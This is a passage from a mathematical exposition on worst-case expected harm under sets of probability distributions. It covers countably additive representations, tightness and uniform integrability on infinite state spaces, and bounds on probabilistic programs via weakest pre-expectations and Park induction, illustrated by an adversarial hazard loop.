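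In the accident example, give the distributions in the rectangle a penalty of 0, and add one more with $m=0.3$, $s=0.2$ and a penalty of 2. Its expected harm is 2.3, or 0.3 after the penalty, so the worst case remains 0.8. If every harm doubles, the rectangle gives 1.6 but the extra distribution gives $4.6-2=2.6$. The penalised worst case more than triples because the harm is now large enough for the unlikely distribution to determine it despite the penalty.

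With penalties, the bound $\overline{E}(h)\le 1$ on harm guarantees that $p\cdot h\le 1+\alpha(p)$ for every $p$. Distributions with zero penalty still have expected harm of at most 1, and for the others the limit rises with the penalty. The extra distribution in the example has a limit of 3, so its expected harm of 2.3 is allowed, although it is more than twice the limit that applies inside the rectangle.

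## What extra conditions does an infinite state space need?

On a finite state space every closed set of distributions is compact, so each sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a member. The finite theorem relies on this compactness. On an infinite state space the Hahn–Banach argument still writes any functional with Peng's four properties as a maximum of linear functionals. But three questions that always have the answer "yes" on a finite space now need separate answers:

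- Are those linear functionals expectations under countably additive distributions? Countable additivity means that the probability of a countable union of disjoint events is the sum of their probabilities, and ordinary probability theory assumes it.
- Does some distribution in the set attain the worst case, or do the expectations only approach it?
- Does only one closed convex set of distributions have the given upper expectation?

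A bound $\overline{E}(h)\le 1$ on expected harm holds for every distribution in the set, whatever the answers to the last two questions. But if the answer to the first is "no", the set may contain no ordinary distribution for the bound to apply to.

### All bounded functions

Suppose the state space is the natural numbers. Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi (2015) recall in *Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures* that the linear functionals Hahn–Banach provides on the bounded functions are expectations under finitely additive distributions. Such a distribution obeys the sum rule for finitely many disjoint events but may break it for infinitely many.

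The functional $\overline{E}(f)=\limsup_n f(n)$, the largest value that $f(n)$ comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often, has all four properties, but no countably additive distribution $p$ satisfies $E_p[f]\le\overline{E}(f)$ for every $f$. The function that equals 1 at a single state and 0 elsewhere has limsup 0, so $p$ would have to give every state probability 0. Countable additivity would then make the total probability 0 instead of 1. Some finitely additive distributions do satisfy this inequality, but they give every finite set of states probability 0. A harm of 1000 in each of the first million states, and 0 after that, therefore has upper expectation 0, so a safety engineer could not use this functional to assess such harms.

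The functional $\overline{E}(f)=\sup_n f(n)$ is the upper expectation of the set of all countably additive distributions on the natural numbers, but Cheridito and colleagues show that this set may contain no distribution that attains the worst case. If $f(n)=1-1/n$, the supremum is 1, and every countably additive distribution gives an expectation below 1. A finitely additive distribution $\mu$ can reach 1, but only by giving probability 0 to each initial segment $\{1,\dots,n\}$, since $f$ is at most $1-1/n$ there and so the expectation is at most $1-\mu\{1,\dots,n\}/n$. The set of all finitely additive distributions has the same upper expectation as the set of all countably additive ones, so the functional has two representing sets.

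The limsup and the supremum behave differently under limits of functions. A functional is continuous from below if $\overline{E}(f_k)$ tends to $\overline{E}(f)$ whenever the functions $f_k$ increase to $f$ at every state, and continuous from above if the same holds for decreasing sequences. Any supremum of countably additive expectations is continuous from below, by the monotone convergence theorem. The limsup is not continuous from below. If $f_k$ is 1 on the first $k$ states and 0 afterwards, then $f_k$ increases to the constant 1, but its limsup is always 0. The supremum is continuous from below but not from above. If $f_k$ is 0 on the first $k$ states and 1 afterwards, then $f_k$ decreases to 0 while its supremum stays at 1.

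### Continuous functions on a compact space

These problems disappear if the state space is compact and Hausdorff (distinct points have disjoint neighbourhoods) and the functions are continuous. By the Riesz representation theorem, every linear functional on the continuous functions that gives nonnegative functions nonnegative values is the integral against a unique regular, countably additive measure. "Regular" means that the measure of any event can be approximated by the measures of compact sets inside it. So the functional $L$ from the Hahn–Banach argument is an ordinary expectation.

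By Dini's theorem, every upper expectation on a compact state space is continuous from above. Suppose continuous functions $f_k$ decrease to 0 at every state. For any $\varepsilon>0$ the sets $\{f_k\ge\varepsilon\}$ are closed and shrink to the empty set, so by compactness one of them is empty. From that $k$ on, $f_k<\varepsilon$ everywhere, so $\overline{E}(f_k)\le\varepsilon$.

Whether a set of distributions is closed depends on the topology, that is, the rule for convergence. The usual choice is the weak topology, in which $p_k$ converges to $p$ when $E_{p_k}[f]$ converges to $E_p[f]$ for every bounded continuous $f$. On a compact Hausdorff space, the regular distributions form a compact set in this topology, and so does every weakly closed convex subset. If such a subset is nonempty, it therefore contains a distribution that gives the worst-case expectation of each continuous $f$, and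 Hahn–Banach separation shows that the upper expectation determines the subset.

The natural numbers become compact if we add a point $\infty$ that they converge to. A function $f$ is continuous on the enlarged space if $f(n)$ converges to $f(\infty)$, in which case $\limsup_n f(n)=f(\infty)$. This is the expectation under a point mass at $\infty$, so a countably additive measure represents the functional, but it puts all its mass on a state that was not in the original model.

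### Tightness

Most applications need something between these two settings. A Polish space has a countable dense subset and a topology that comes from a complete metric. Examples are the natural numbers, the real line, and the space of continuous paths through time. On $C_b$, the bounded continuous functions on a Polish space, continuity from below is necessary and sufficient for a countably additive representation. Delbaen (2022), in *Convex Increasing Functionals on $C_b(X)$ Spaces*, proves sufficiency by placing the Polish space inside a compact metric space and applying the Riesz theorem there. Continuity from below then lets him leave out the measures that put mass on the added points.

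The restriction to continuous functions matters because a sublinear functional on all bounded measurable functions can be continuous from below even when no countably additive distribution satisfies its bounds. *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on $C_b$* (Nendel, 2022) cites an example.

Attainment requires more. A set $\mathcal{M}$ of distributions is tight if for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a compact set $K$ of states such that $p(K)\ge 1-\varepsilon$ for every $p$ in $\mathcal{M}$. Each single distribution on a Polish space is tight, so the condition adds only that, for each $\varepsilon$, the same $K$ must work for all of $\mathcal{M}$. Prohorov's theorem says that $\mathcal{M}$ is tight exactly when it is weakly relatively compact, which means that every sequence in $\mathcal{M}$ has a subsequence that converges weakly to some distribution, possibly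 outside $\mathcal{M}$. Denis, Hu and Peng (2008) prove in *Function spaces and capacity related to a Sublinear Expectation* that the upper expectation of $\mathcal{M}$ is continuous from above on $C_b$ if and only if $\mathcal{M}$ is weakly relatively compact. They state the continuity only for sequences that decrease to 0, but the general case follows because subadditivity gives $0\le\overline{E}(f_k)-\overline{E}(f)\le\overline{E}(f_k-f)$ when $f_k$ decreases to $f$.

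One direction follows from Dini's theorem. If $\mathcal{M}$ is tight, then for any $\varepsilon>0$ there is a compact set $K$ whose complement has probability at most $\varepsilon$ under every distribution in $\mathcal{M}$. If continuous functions $f_k$ decrease to 0, Dini's theorem implies that they are eventually below $\varepsilon$ everywhere on $K$. Outside $K$ they are at most $\max f_1$, so eventually $\overline{E}(f_k)\le\varepsilon+\varepsilon\max f_1$.

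For the other direction, suppose that $\overline{E}$ is continuous from above. For each positive whole number $j$, countably many open balls of radius $1/j$ cover the space. Let $F_n$ be the closed set that the first $n$ balls leave uncovered. These sets shrink to the empty set, and there are continuous functions that equal 1 on $F_n$ and decrease to 0 everywhere as $n$ grows. Continuity from above then makes the upper probability of $F_n$ tend to 0, so finitely many balls cover all but probability $\varepsilon 2^{-j}$ or less under every distribution in $\mathcal{M}$. Let $K_j$ be the union of the closed versions of these balls, and let $K$ be the intersection of the $K_j$ over all $j$. The set $K$ is closed and, for every $j$, lies within finitely many balls of radius $1/j$, so it is compact when the space is complete. The probability outside $K$ is at most $\varepsilon(1/2+1/4+\cdots)=\varepsilon$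 under every distribution in $\mathcal{M}$.

The simplest set that fails the test consists of the point masses at 1, 2, 3 and so on. The compact subsets of the natural numbers are the finite ones, and every finite set has probability 0 under some of these point masses. No subsequence converges to a distribution, because a limit would have to give each number probability 0. The upper expectation is $\sup_n f(n)$, which we have seen is not continuous from above.

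Compare this with a set from Denis and colleagues. Let $P_1$ be the point mass at 1, and for $n\ge 2$ let $P_n$ give probability $1-1/n$ to state 1 and $1/n$ to state $n$. Some mass still moves out to infinity, but ever less of it, so $P_n$ converges weakly to $P_1$ and the set is weakly compact. The three functionals on the natural numbers compare as follows:

| Upper expectation of $f$ | Continuous from below | Continuous from above | Countably additive worst case for every bounded $f$ |
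|---|---|---|---|
| $\limsup_n f(n)$ | no | no | no |
| $\sup_n f(n)$ | yes | no | no |
| $\sup_n\{(1-\tfrac1n)f(1)+\tfrac1n f(n)\}$ | yes | yes | yes |

If $\mathcal{M}$ is tight and weakly closed, it attains the worst case for every $f$ in $C_b$. For each $k$ there is a $p_k$ in $\mathcal{M}$ with $E_{p_k}[f]\ge\overline{E}(f)-1/k$. Some subsequence converges weakly to a member $p$ of $\mathcal{M}$, and because $f$ is bounded and continuous, $E_p[f]=\overline{E}(f)$. Conversely, Delbaen shows that if a set attains the worst case for every function in $C_b$, its upper expectation is continuous from above.

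### Checking a model on a non-compact space

A bound on the mean often makes tightness easy to verify. Suppose the state is the size of a chemical spill, which can be any nonnegative number of tonnes, and every distribution in the set has a mean of at most 5. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a spill of 500 tonnes or more is at most $5/500=0.01$ under every distribution in the set. The compact interval from 0 to 500 therefore has probability at least 0.99, and in general the interval from 0 to $5/\varepsilon$ has probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The same method works when the state consists of finitely many real coordinates, because closed balls are then compact. Closed balls in a space of paths are not compact, so the modeller must also limit how sharply the paths can vary.

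The modeller must check closedness separately. For example, the set of distributions with a mean spill of exactly 5 tonnes is not closed. A spill of $5n$ tonnes with probability $1/n$, and no spill otherwise, has mean 5 for every $n$, but as $n$ grows these distributions converge weakly to "no spill", whose mean is 0. Weak limits preserve an upper bound on the mean spill but not always a lower bound. Replacing the set with its closure does not change the upper expectation of any function in $C_b$, so the modeller can safely use the closure when the harm function is in $C_b$.

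One can also test for tightness on the functional alone. For each $\varepsilon$, look for a compact set $K$ such that $\overline{E}(f)\le\varepsilon$ for every continuous $f$ that vanishes on $K$ and lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere. If such a $K$ exists, two functions with values between $-r$ and $r$ satisfy

$$|\overline{E}(f)-\overline{E}(g)|\le\sup_{x\in K}|f(x)-g(x)|+2r\varepsilon,$$

so what happens outside $K$ hardly matters. Nendel proves that an estimate of this form, with a constant in front of the supremum, characterises continuity from above for all convex monotone functionals on $C_b$. He expresses it through the "mixed topology", in which a sequence of functions converges if the functions have a common bound and converge uniformly on every compact set. Continuity from below is the weaker, one-sided condition that small changes on $K$ and bounded changes outside it cannot lower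 $\overline{E}(f)$ by much, where $K$ may depend on $f$. The supremum on the natural numbers meets this weaker condition, since $K$ can be a single state where $f$ is close to its supremum.

### Which convex sets does the functional determine?

On a Polish space, an upper expectation on $C_b$ determines a unique weakly closed convex set of countably additive distributions, whether or not the set is tight. The separation argument from the finite case carries over because, by Hahn–Banach, a bounded continuous function separates the set from any distribution outside it.

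The set must be weakly closed, because closure in total variation is not enough. Convergence in total variation is stricter than weak convergence and requires the probabilities of all events to converge uniformly. On the interval $[0,1]$, the distributions that have a density form a convex set that is closed in total variation. Its upper expectation for a continuous function is the function's maximum, because densities can concentrate near any point. The set of all distributions on $[0,1]$ has the same upper expectation for every continuous function, so the upper expectation does not distinguish the two sets.

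Li and Lin (2015), in *Generalized Wasserstein distance and weak convergence of sublinear expectations*, add a quantitative version of uniqueness. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. For two sets of distributions, Li and Lin take the greatest distance from a member of either set to the nearest member of the other. They prove that, for weakly compact convex sets whose tails satisfy a uniform condition, this distance equals the largest difference between the sets' upper expectations for any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. So if two teams' credal sets are 0.01 apart and the harm function changes by at most 3 per unit, the teams' worst-case expected harms differ by at most 0.03.

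### With and without a reference distribution

A set of distributions is dominated if there is a reference distribution $P$ such that every event with probability 0 under $P$ has probability 0 under all of them. One can then ignore differences between functions on such events. In this setting, Nendel notes, continuity from below is again equivalent to a countably additive representation, this time on all bounded measurable functions. Financial mathematicians use a closely related condition called the Fatou property. It requires that if the functions $f_k$ have a common bound and converge to $f$ with $P$-probability 1, then

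$$\overline{E}(f)\le\liminf_k\overline{E}(f_k).$$

With the Fatou property, if approximations $f_k$ to a harm function $f$ all have a worst-case expected harm of at most 1, their limit $f$ does too. The Lebesgue property is stronger and requires $\overline{E}(f_k)$ to converge to $\overline{E}(f)$. The supremum on the natural numbers, with a reference distribution that gives every number positive probability, has the Fatou property but not the Lebesgue property.

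Many sets have no dominating reference distribution. The point masses on $[0,1]$ are an example, since such a distribution would have to give positive probability to uncountably many points. Uncertain volatility, where the size of a price's random fluctuations is known only to lie in an interval, causes the same difficulty. Volatility can be computed from a continuously observed price path, so models with different constant volatilities give probability 1 to disjoint sets of paths. Peng's G-expectation is a standard functional for this case.

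Nendel points out that continuity from above on all bounded measurable functions implies that a reference distribution exists, so it fails when there is none. For the set of point masses on $[0,1]$, for example, the open intervals $(0,1/k)$ shrink to the empty set, but each has upper probability 1. This set of point masses is still weakly compact, so its upper expectation is continuous from above on continuous functions.

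For continuous functions, a countable subset can replace an undominated set of distributions. Bion-Nadal and Kervarec (2012), in *Risk Measuring Under Model Uncertainty*, prove that any weakly relatively compact set on a Polish space has a countable subset with the same upper expectation for $|f|$, for every $f$ in $C_b$. A weighted average of the subset's members then serves as its reference distribution. On $[0,1]$, the point masses at rational numbers are enough, because a continuous function comes arbitrarily close to its maximum at rational points. But this subset gives upper probability 0 to the event that the state equals $1/\sqrt 2$, while the full set gives it upper probability 1. Using the subset can therefore understate the upper probability of a harm that occurs only at isolated values.

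### Harm that jumps at a threshold

Failure criteria often have thresholds, and it matters whether the threshold itself counts as failure. If pressure varies continuously with the state, "pressure at least 100" is a closed event and "pressure above 100" is an open one. In a weak limit, probability can move onto the boundary of an event but not off it, so a closed event can gain probability and an open event can lose it.

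When the set is weakly compact, each closed event therefore has a distribution in the set that attains its upper probability. Denis and colleagues also show that if closed events shrink to a closed event $F$, their upper probabilities decrease to that of $F$. Both results extend to bounded harm functions that are upper semicontinuous, meaning that "harm at least $t$" is a closed event for every $t$.

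Even if a set of distributions is weakly compact, it may contain none that attains the upper probability of an open event. On $[0,1]$, for each positive integer $k$, let $Q_k$ give probability $1-1/k$ to the point $1/k$ and probability $1/k$ to 0. These distributions form a weakly compact set, since they converge to $Q_1$, the point mass at 0. The event "greater than 0" has upper probability 1, but no $Q_k$ and no mixture of them gives it probability 1. When failure means exceeding a threshold, a modeller who needs a worst-case distribution should count the threshold itself as a failure, because that makes the event closed.

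The values of $\overline{E}$ on $C_b$ determine these probabilities. The upper probability of an open event is the supremum of $\overline{E}(f)$ over nonnegative continuous functions $f$ that lie below its indicator. If the set of distributions is weakly compact, the upper probability of a closed event is the infimum of $\overline{E}(f)$ over bounded continuous functions $f$ above its indicator. The upper probability of any other Borel event (one built from open sets by countably many set operations) is the supremum of the upper probabilities of the compact sets inside it, again by a result of Denis and colleagues. *Kolmogorov type and general extension results for nonlinear expectations* (2015) uses this principle to extend convex expectations that are continuous from above, and notes that the extension to all bounded measurable functions may lose that continuity.

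This calculation returns the original set's upper probabilities only if the set is closed. Bion-Nadal and Kervarec consider the point masses at a sequence $x_1,x_2,\dots$ in $(0,1)$ that converges to 0, and the event $A$ that the state is none of these numbers. Each point mass gives $A$ probability 0, but approximation by continuous functions gives $A$ the value 1, because the point mass at 0 belongs to the set's closure and gives $A$ probability 1. Closing a set can therefore raise an event's upper probability but never lower it.

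### Nested expectations and measurable selection

When uncertainty resolves in stages, the worst case at one stage becomes the harm function for the stage before. Let $x$ be the first outcome, $\mathcal{M}_x$ the set of distributions for the second outcome given $x$, and

$$V(x)=\sup_{p\in\mathcal{M}_x}E_p[h(x,\cdot)].$$

$V$ must be measurable to have an expectation, meaning that for every $t$, "$V$ is greater than $t$" is an event with a probability. Suppose a sensor reading $x$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, and given $x$, an accident with harm 10 has probability at most $u(x)$. The worst-case expected harm is then $V(x)=10u(x)$. If $u$ is 0.2 on a non-measurable set of readings and 0.1 elsewhere, each $\mathcal{M}_x$ is unproblematic but $V$ has no expectation.

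Most of the difficulty goes away if $h$ is a Borel function and the pairs $(x,p)$ with $p$ in $\mathcal{M}_x$ form a Borel set. The set of readings $x$ where $V(x)>t$ is then a projection of a Borel set. This projection may not be Borel, but for any distribution of $x$ it differs from some Borel set only by a subset of an event of probability 0, so its probability is well defined.

To show that the nested value is the worst case over joint distributions of both outcomes, one must also choose a distribution $p_x$ for each $x$ that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the worst case. This choice must vary measurably with $x$, and measurable selection theorems provide one that does under the same assumptions. Drawing $x$ first and then the second outcome from $p_x$ gives a joint distribution whose expected harm is within $\varepsilon$ of the nested value. In the sensor example, $p_x$ is the distribution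 with accident probability exactly $u(x)$. On a countable state space every choice is measurable, so neither problem arises.

Denis and colleagues avoid a general selection theorem in their model of uncertain volatility. Their distributions come from strategies that set the volatility of a single Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. They combine two strategies by observing the path up to a certain time and then following whichever has the larger conditional expectation, so the combined strategy achieves the larger value in every case. Repeating this gives a sequence of strategies whose conditional expectations rise to the worst case. The worst case is therefore measurable, because it is a limit of measurable functions.

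### Unbounded harm

The attainment results so far assumed bounded harm. When harm is unbounded, tightness alone does not ensure that the worst case is attained, or even finite. The earlier distributions $P_n$ give probability $1/n$ to state $n$ and the rest to state 1. If the harm is $h(n)=n$, the expected harm under $P_n$ is $(1-1/n)+1=2-1/n$ for $n\ge 2$, so the worst case is 2. No member of the set attains it, and neither does any mixture, although the set is weakly compact. The weak limit $P_1$ has an expected harm of only 1, because state $n$ contributes 1 to the expectation under each $P_n$ with $n\ge 2$, and that contribution is lost in the limit. If the harm is $n^2$ instead, the expected harm under $P_n$ exceeds $n$ for $n\ge 2$, so the worst case is infinite.

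The missing condition is uniform integrability, which requires

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\overline{E}\big(|h|\,1_{\{|h|>N\}}\big)=0.$$

Uniform integrability means that the part of the expectation due to very large harms becomes negligible under all the distributions at once. In the example with $h(n)=n$, this part is always 1. Denis and colleagues show that if $h$ is continuous and uniformly integrable, then whenever distributions in the set converge weakly, their expectations of $h$ converge to that of the limit, so a weakly compact set attains the worst case. Uniform integrability holds if some function of $|h|$ that grows faster than $|h|$, such as its square, has a finite upper expectation. If $\overline{E}(h^2)\le C$, then the part of the expectation from $|h|>N$ is at most $C/N$, because $|h|\le h^2/N$ there.

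Cheridito and colleagues build the same requirement into the space of functions by requiring that, for every nonnegative function in the space, another function in the space outgrows it outside compact sets. If the functional is finite throughout such a space of continuous functions, then for each function some countably additive measure attains the functional's value.

The condition also determines whether one can safely cap the harm function in a calculation. For the distributions $P_n$ and the harm $h(n)=n$, capping the harm at 10 gives a worst case of 1.9, which would pass a limit of 1.95 even though the true worst case is 2. A bound on the second moment limits the error from capping, and one can add that error bound to the capped value. If $\overline{E}(h^2)\le 4$ and the cap is 200, capping lowers the worst case by at most $4/200=0.02$, so a capped worst case of 0.98 or less proves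 that expected harm is at most 1.

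## How is a worst-case expectation computed through a program?

The nested calculation for uncertainty that resolves in stages also works for a program, which may have thousands of stages, or no fixed number if it contains a loop. A state assigns a value to each of the program's variables. There are only countably many states here, so measurability causes no difficulty. The calculation starts from the harm in each final state and moves backwards through the program, one command at a time.

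The usual language for such calculations is pGCL, the probabilistic guarded command language. It descends from a small language that Edsger Dijkstra used to reason about programs in the 1970s. Dijkstra's language included demonic choice, written $C_1\sqcap C_2$, which runs either $C_1$ or $C_2$. Neither has a probability, and we assume an adversary picks the one that is worse for us. Dexter Kozen replaced demonic choice with probabilistic choice in the early 1980s. McIver and Morgan keep both kinds of choice in *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*.

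A program with both kinds of choice can express imprecise probabilities. For example, it can model a coin within 1 per cent of fair as a demonic choice between a coin with probability 0.49 of heads and one with probability 0.51. An adversary who may also randomise between the two coins can produce any probability in between, so the possible distributions form a credal set. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) describes pGCL programs in general as functions from initial states to sets of distributions over final states. The backward calculation gives the functional corresponding to each set.

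### The rules

Let $f$ be a nonnegative function of the final state. The weakest pre-expectation $wp(C)(f)$ is a function of the initial state. It gives the smallest expected value of $f$ to which an adversary can hold us when the program $C$ runs from that state. The map $wp(C)$ is called an expectation transformer, because McIver and Morgan use the word "expectation" for any such function of the state. These are the rules:

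| Program $C$ | $wp(C)(f)$ |
|---|---|
| skip (do nothing) | $f$ |
| $x := e$ | $f$ with $e$ in place of $x$ |
| $C_1;\,C_2$ | $wp(C_1)(wp(C_2)(f))$ |
| if $B$ then $C_1$ else $C_2$ | $wp(C_1)(f)$ where $B$ is true, $wp(C_2)(f)$ where it is false |
| $C_1$ with probability $p$, otherwise $C_2$ | $p\,wp(C_1)(f)+(1-p)\,wp(C_2)(f)$ |
| $C_1\sqcap C_2$ | $\min\{wp(C_1)(f),\,wp(C_2)(f)\}$ |
| while $B$ do $C_1$ | the least $X$ that equals $wp(C_1)(X)$ where $B$ is true and $f$ where it is false |

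$X$ appears on both sides of the equation in the loop rule because the program reaches the same loop again after one pass through the body. The equation can have several solutions, called fixed points, and the rule uses the smallest.

McIver and Morgan apply the rules to a program that sets $x$ to either $-y$ or $+y$, where an adversary decides whether the probability of $-y$ is 1/3 or 3/4. Let $f$ be 1 if $x\ge 0$ at the end and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is the probability that $x\ge 0$. If $y$ is negative, only $x:=-y$ makes $x\ge 0$, so the minimum probability is 1/3. If $y$ is positive, only $x:=+y$ does, so the minimum is 1/4. If $y$ is zero, $x\ge 0$ is certain. The adversary's best option therefore depends on the state, and the rules determine it separately for each state.

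The worst-case expectation also depends on the order of the choices. Suppose an adversary sets $x$ to 0 or 1, a fair coin sets $y$ to 0 or 1, and $f$ is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If the adversary moves first, the guaranteed probability of a match is 1/2. If the coin is flipped first, the adversary can always choose the other value, so the guarantee falls to 0. The calculus therefore assumes an adversary who knows the current state but cannot foresee later coin flips. When a demonic choice represents ignorance about a hazard that cannot react to the state, the bound is still valid but may be loose.

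### Minimising payoff or maximising harm

McIver and Morgan's adversary minimises $f$, which is appropriate when $f$ is a payoff. If $f$ measures harm, the rule for $\sqcap$ needs a maximum instead of a minimum. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (2023) writes the minimising transformer as dwp, for "demonic", and the maximising one as awp, for "angelic", and notes that they coincide for programs without $\sqcap$. The name "angelic" is unfortunate when $f$ measures harm, because awp then gives the worst case.

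The other option is to keep the minimising transformer and turn harm into payoff. If the harm $h$ lies between 0 and 1, one can minimise the expected value of $1-h$ and subtract the result from 1. The rule $\overline{E}(h)=-\underline{E}(-h)$ does not apply directly because pGCL functions must be nonnegative. Both options give the same result when the program is certain to terminate.

### A loop with an adversarial hazard

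Consider a machine that works in rounds. In each round an adversary sets the hazard $q$ to 0.01 or 0.02. With probability $q$ an accident of harm 1 occurs and the loop ends. Otherwise the machine stops safely with probability 0.1, or continues to the next round. In pGCL, with a variable $s$ that starts as "running":

```
while s = running do
    ( s := harmed with probability 0.01, otherwise
          ( s := safe with probability 0.1, otherwise skip ) )
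  ⊓
    ( s := harmed with probability 0.02, otherwise
          ( s := safe with probability 0.1, otherwise skip ) )
```

The harm function $h$ is 1 in the state "harmed" and 0 in the other two. Let $v$ be the worst-case expected harm from "running". A round with hazard $q$ leads to harm 1 with probability $q$ and back to "running" with probability $0.9(1-q)$, so the loop rule, with a maximum for the adversary, gives

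$$v=\max\{0.01+0.891v,\ 0.02+0.882v\}.$$

The second expression is the larger one whenever $v$ is at most 1. Solving $v=0.02+0.882v$ gives

$$v=\frac{0.02}{0.118}\approx 0.1695.$$

The denominator is the probability that a round with hazard 0.02 ends the loop, so the fraction is the probability that the loop ends in an accident. An adversary who always chose a hazard of 0.01 would cause expected harm of only $0.01/0.109$, or about 0.092.

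We can also compute this value by iteration. If we count only harm in the first $n$ rounds, the worst case is 0.02 for one round, about 0.038 for two and about 0.121 for ten, and it rises towards 0.1695 as $n$ grows. In general, we get the least solution by starting from the function that is zero everywhere, applying the right-hand side of the loop equation repeatedly, and taking the limit. For Markov decision processes, this procedure is called value iteration.

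### Proving the bound by induction

Few loops have an equation that one can solve by hand, but checking a proposed bound is often easy. Let $I$ be 1 in "harmed", 0 in "safe" and 0.17 in "running". To prove that $I$ bounds the worst-case harm from every state, it is enough that one round never raises its expected value, whichever hazard the adversary picks:

$$0.01+0.891\times 0.17=0.16147\le 0.17,$$
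$$0.02+0.882\times 0.17=0.16994\le 0.17.$$

So expected harm is at most 0.17. An adversary can choose among $2^n$ sequences of hazards over $n$ rounds, and may base each choice on the past or on a coin flip, but these two inequalities cover every strategy. They also cover every hazard $q$ between 0.01 and 0.02, because the expected value after one round is linear in $q$ and so is largest at an endpoint. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) extends the calculus to choices among unboundedly many options and shows how to check candidate bounds for loops with such choices.

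The general rule is Park induction. Let $\Phi$ be the map that takes a function $X$ to the right-hand side of the loop equation, and write $\mathrm{lfp}\,\Phi$ for its least fixed point. Then

$$\Phi(I)\le I\ \text{ in every state}\quad\text{implies}\quad \mathrm{lfp}\,\Phi\le I.$$

A function $I$ with $\Phi(I)\le I$ is called an inductive upper bound, or a superinvariant. Monotonicity of $\Phi$ is enough to keep every step of the iteration from zero, and therefore its limit, at or below $I$. Since $0\le I$, we have $\Phi(0)\le\Phi(I)\le I$. Applying $\Phi$ again gives $\Phi(\Phi(0))\le\Phi(I)\le I$, and the same argument applies to every later step.

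*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (2026) points out that the rule needs neither bounded harm nor a proof that the loop ends. Hark, Kaminski and colleagues (2019) give an example with unbounded values in *Aiming Low Is Harder*. In each round, a loop flips a fair coin and either stops or adds 1 to a counter $b$. The candidate is $b+1$ while the loop is running and $b$ once it has stopped. From a running state, the candidate's expected value after one round is $\tfrac12 b+\tfrac12(b+2)=b+1$, so the expected final value of the counter is at most one more than its initial value.

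A true bound can fail the check. If we raise $I$ from 0 to 0.5 in the state "safe" of the hazard loop, $I$ remains above the true worst case in every state. But the expected value of $I$ after a round with hazard 0.02 becomes $0.02+0.98(0.1\times 0.5+0.9\times 0.17)\approx 0.219$, which exceeds 0.17. A failed check may therefore mean only that the candidate needs to be tighter in another state.

A sequence of random amounts is a supermartingale if the expected next amount, given everything so far, is never more than the current one. Let $M_n$ be the value of $I$ in the state after $n$ rounds, where the state stays the same once the loop has ended. The inequality $\Phi(I)\le I$ makes $M_n$ a supermartingale under every strategy, so its expectation never rises above the initial value. $M_n$ is at least the harm in a finished run and at least zero in an unfinished one, so the expected harm from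 runs that finish within $n$ rounds is at most the initial value of $I$, for every $n$. Letting $n$ grow extends this bound to all runs that ever finish.

### Why lower bounds are harder

Hark and colleagues warn that reversing both inequalities does not give a sound rule for lower bounds, because $I\le\Phi(I)$ does not in general imply $I\le\mathrm{lfp}\,\Phi$. A simple counterexample is a loop whose condition is always true and whose body does nothing. Here $\Phi(X)=X$, so every function satisfies the premise, and the reversed rule would "prove" an expected harm of at least 1000. But the loop never reaches a final state, so its least fixed point is 0.

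The same thing happens in the hazard loop if the adversary gets a third option, to let a round pass with no accident and no stop. The equation becomes

$$v=\max\{0.01+0.891v,\ 0.02+0.882v,\ v\},$$

and every number from 0.1695 upwards solves it. Waiting cannot cause an accident, so the worst case is still 0.1695, the least solution. Park induction still proves the upper bound of 0.17, since the new option adds only the inequality $0.17\le 0.17$. The reversed rule, however, would accept 0.5 as a lower bound. The false value survives because an unfinished run keeps the value that $I$ assigns to "running", and an adversary who waits forever never has to replace it with actual harm.

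A sound rule must ensure that what $I$ assigns to unfinished runs vanishes in the limit. This always holds if $I$ is bounded and the loop ends with probability 1. Hark and colleagues give more general side conditions, based on uniform integrability, that require applying a variant of $\Phi$ only finitely many times. They use their method to show that collecting $N$ different coupons, drawn at random with replacement, has an expected running time of at least $N(1+\tfrac12+\cdots+\tfrac1N)$.

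Any single strategy for the adversary gives a lower bound on the worst case. If the adversary fixes the hazard at 0.02 in the original loop, the loop ends with probability 1. Since $0.02+0.882\times 0.169\approx 0.16906$, the value 0.169 satisfies the reversed inequality, so the worst case lies between 0.169 and 0.17. Cutting the loop off after a fixed number of rounds also gives a valid lower bound, without side conditions. For example, counting the harm in the first 23 rounds is enough to refute the claim that expected harm is at most 0.16.

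### Runs that never end

A run that loops forever contributes nothing to $wp$. The final states then have a subdistribution with total mass below one, and the missing mass is the probability of divergence. McIver and Morgan chose this convention because they think an endless computation should be worth nothing. This is the harshest possible treatment of a payoff but the most lenient treatment of harm. A controller that hangs in every run has an expected harm of 0 and meets any upper bound on it, even if the plant it controls is overheating.

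One way to charge for divergence is to use the payoff $1-h$. A diverging run has payoff 0, which is equivalent to harm 1, so

$$1-\mathrm{dwp}(C)(1-h)=\sup\,\{\text{expected harm}+\text{probability of divergence}\},$$

where the supremum is over the adversary's strategies. In the original hazard loop the minimum payoff is $0.098/0.118$, or about 0.8305, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.1695 as before. With the waiting option the minimum payoff drops to 0, because the adversary can wait forever, and the charged harm is 1. If harm goes up to some $M$ greater than 1, one can divide it by $M$ first, and a diverging run then counts as the maximum harm.

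With this charge, Park induction no longer proves an upper bound on harm, because such a bound is now a lower bound on payoff. In terms of harm, the charged value is the greatest fixed point of $\Phi$ among functions with values between 0 and 1, and a function with $\Phi(I)\le I$ may lie below it. With the waiting option, for example, the candidate 0.17 passes the check although the charged harm is 1. One can instead approach the greatest fixed point from above. For the original loop, if the iteration starts with harm 1 in "running", the value falls below 0.17 after 59 applications of $\Phi$, which proves the bound with divergence included.

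It is often easier to prove separately that the program ends with probability 1, because the bound then doesn't have to account for runs that never end. Each round of the original hazard loop ends it with probability at least 0.109, so the probability of still running after $n$ rounds is at most $0.891^n$, which tends to 0. Park induction then gives the same bound of 0.17 with just two inequalities.

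If delay is harmful, one can add a penalty for every round. *J-P* (2024) includes a command for this, which adds a fixed amount to the total whenever the program reaches it. With a penalty of 0.001 per round, the worst case of the original loop rises to $0.021/0.118$, or about 0.178. With the waiting option, it becomes infinite because the adversary can add rounds without limit.

### Proof assistants and verifiers

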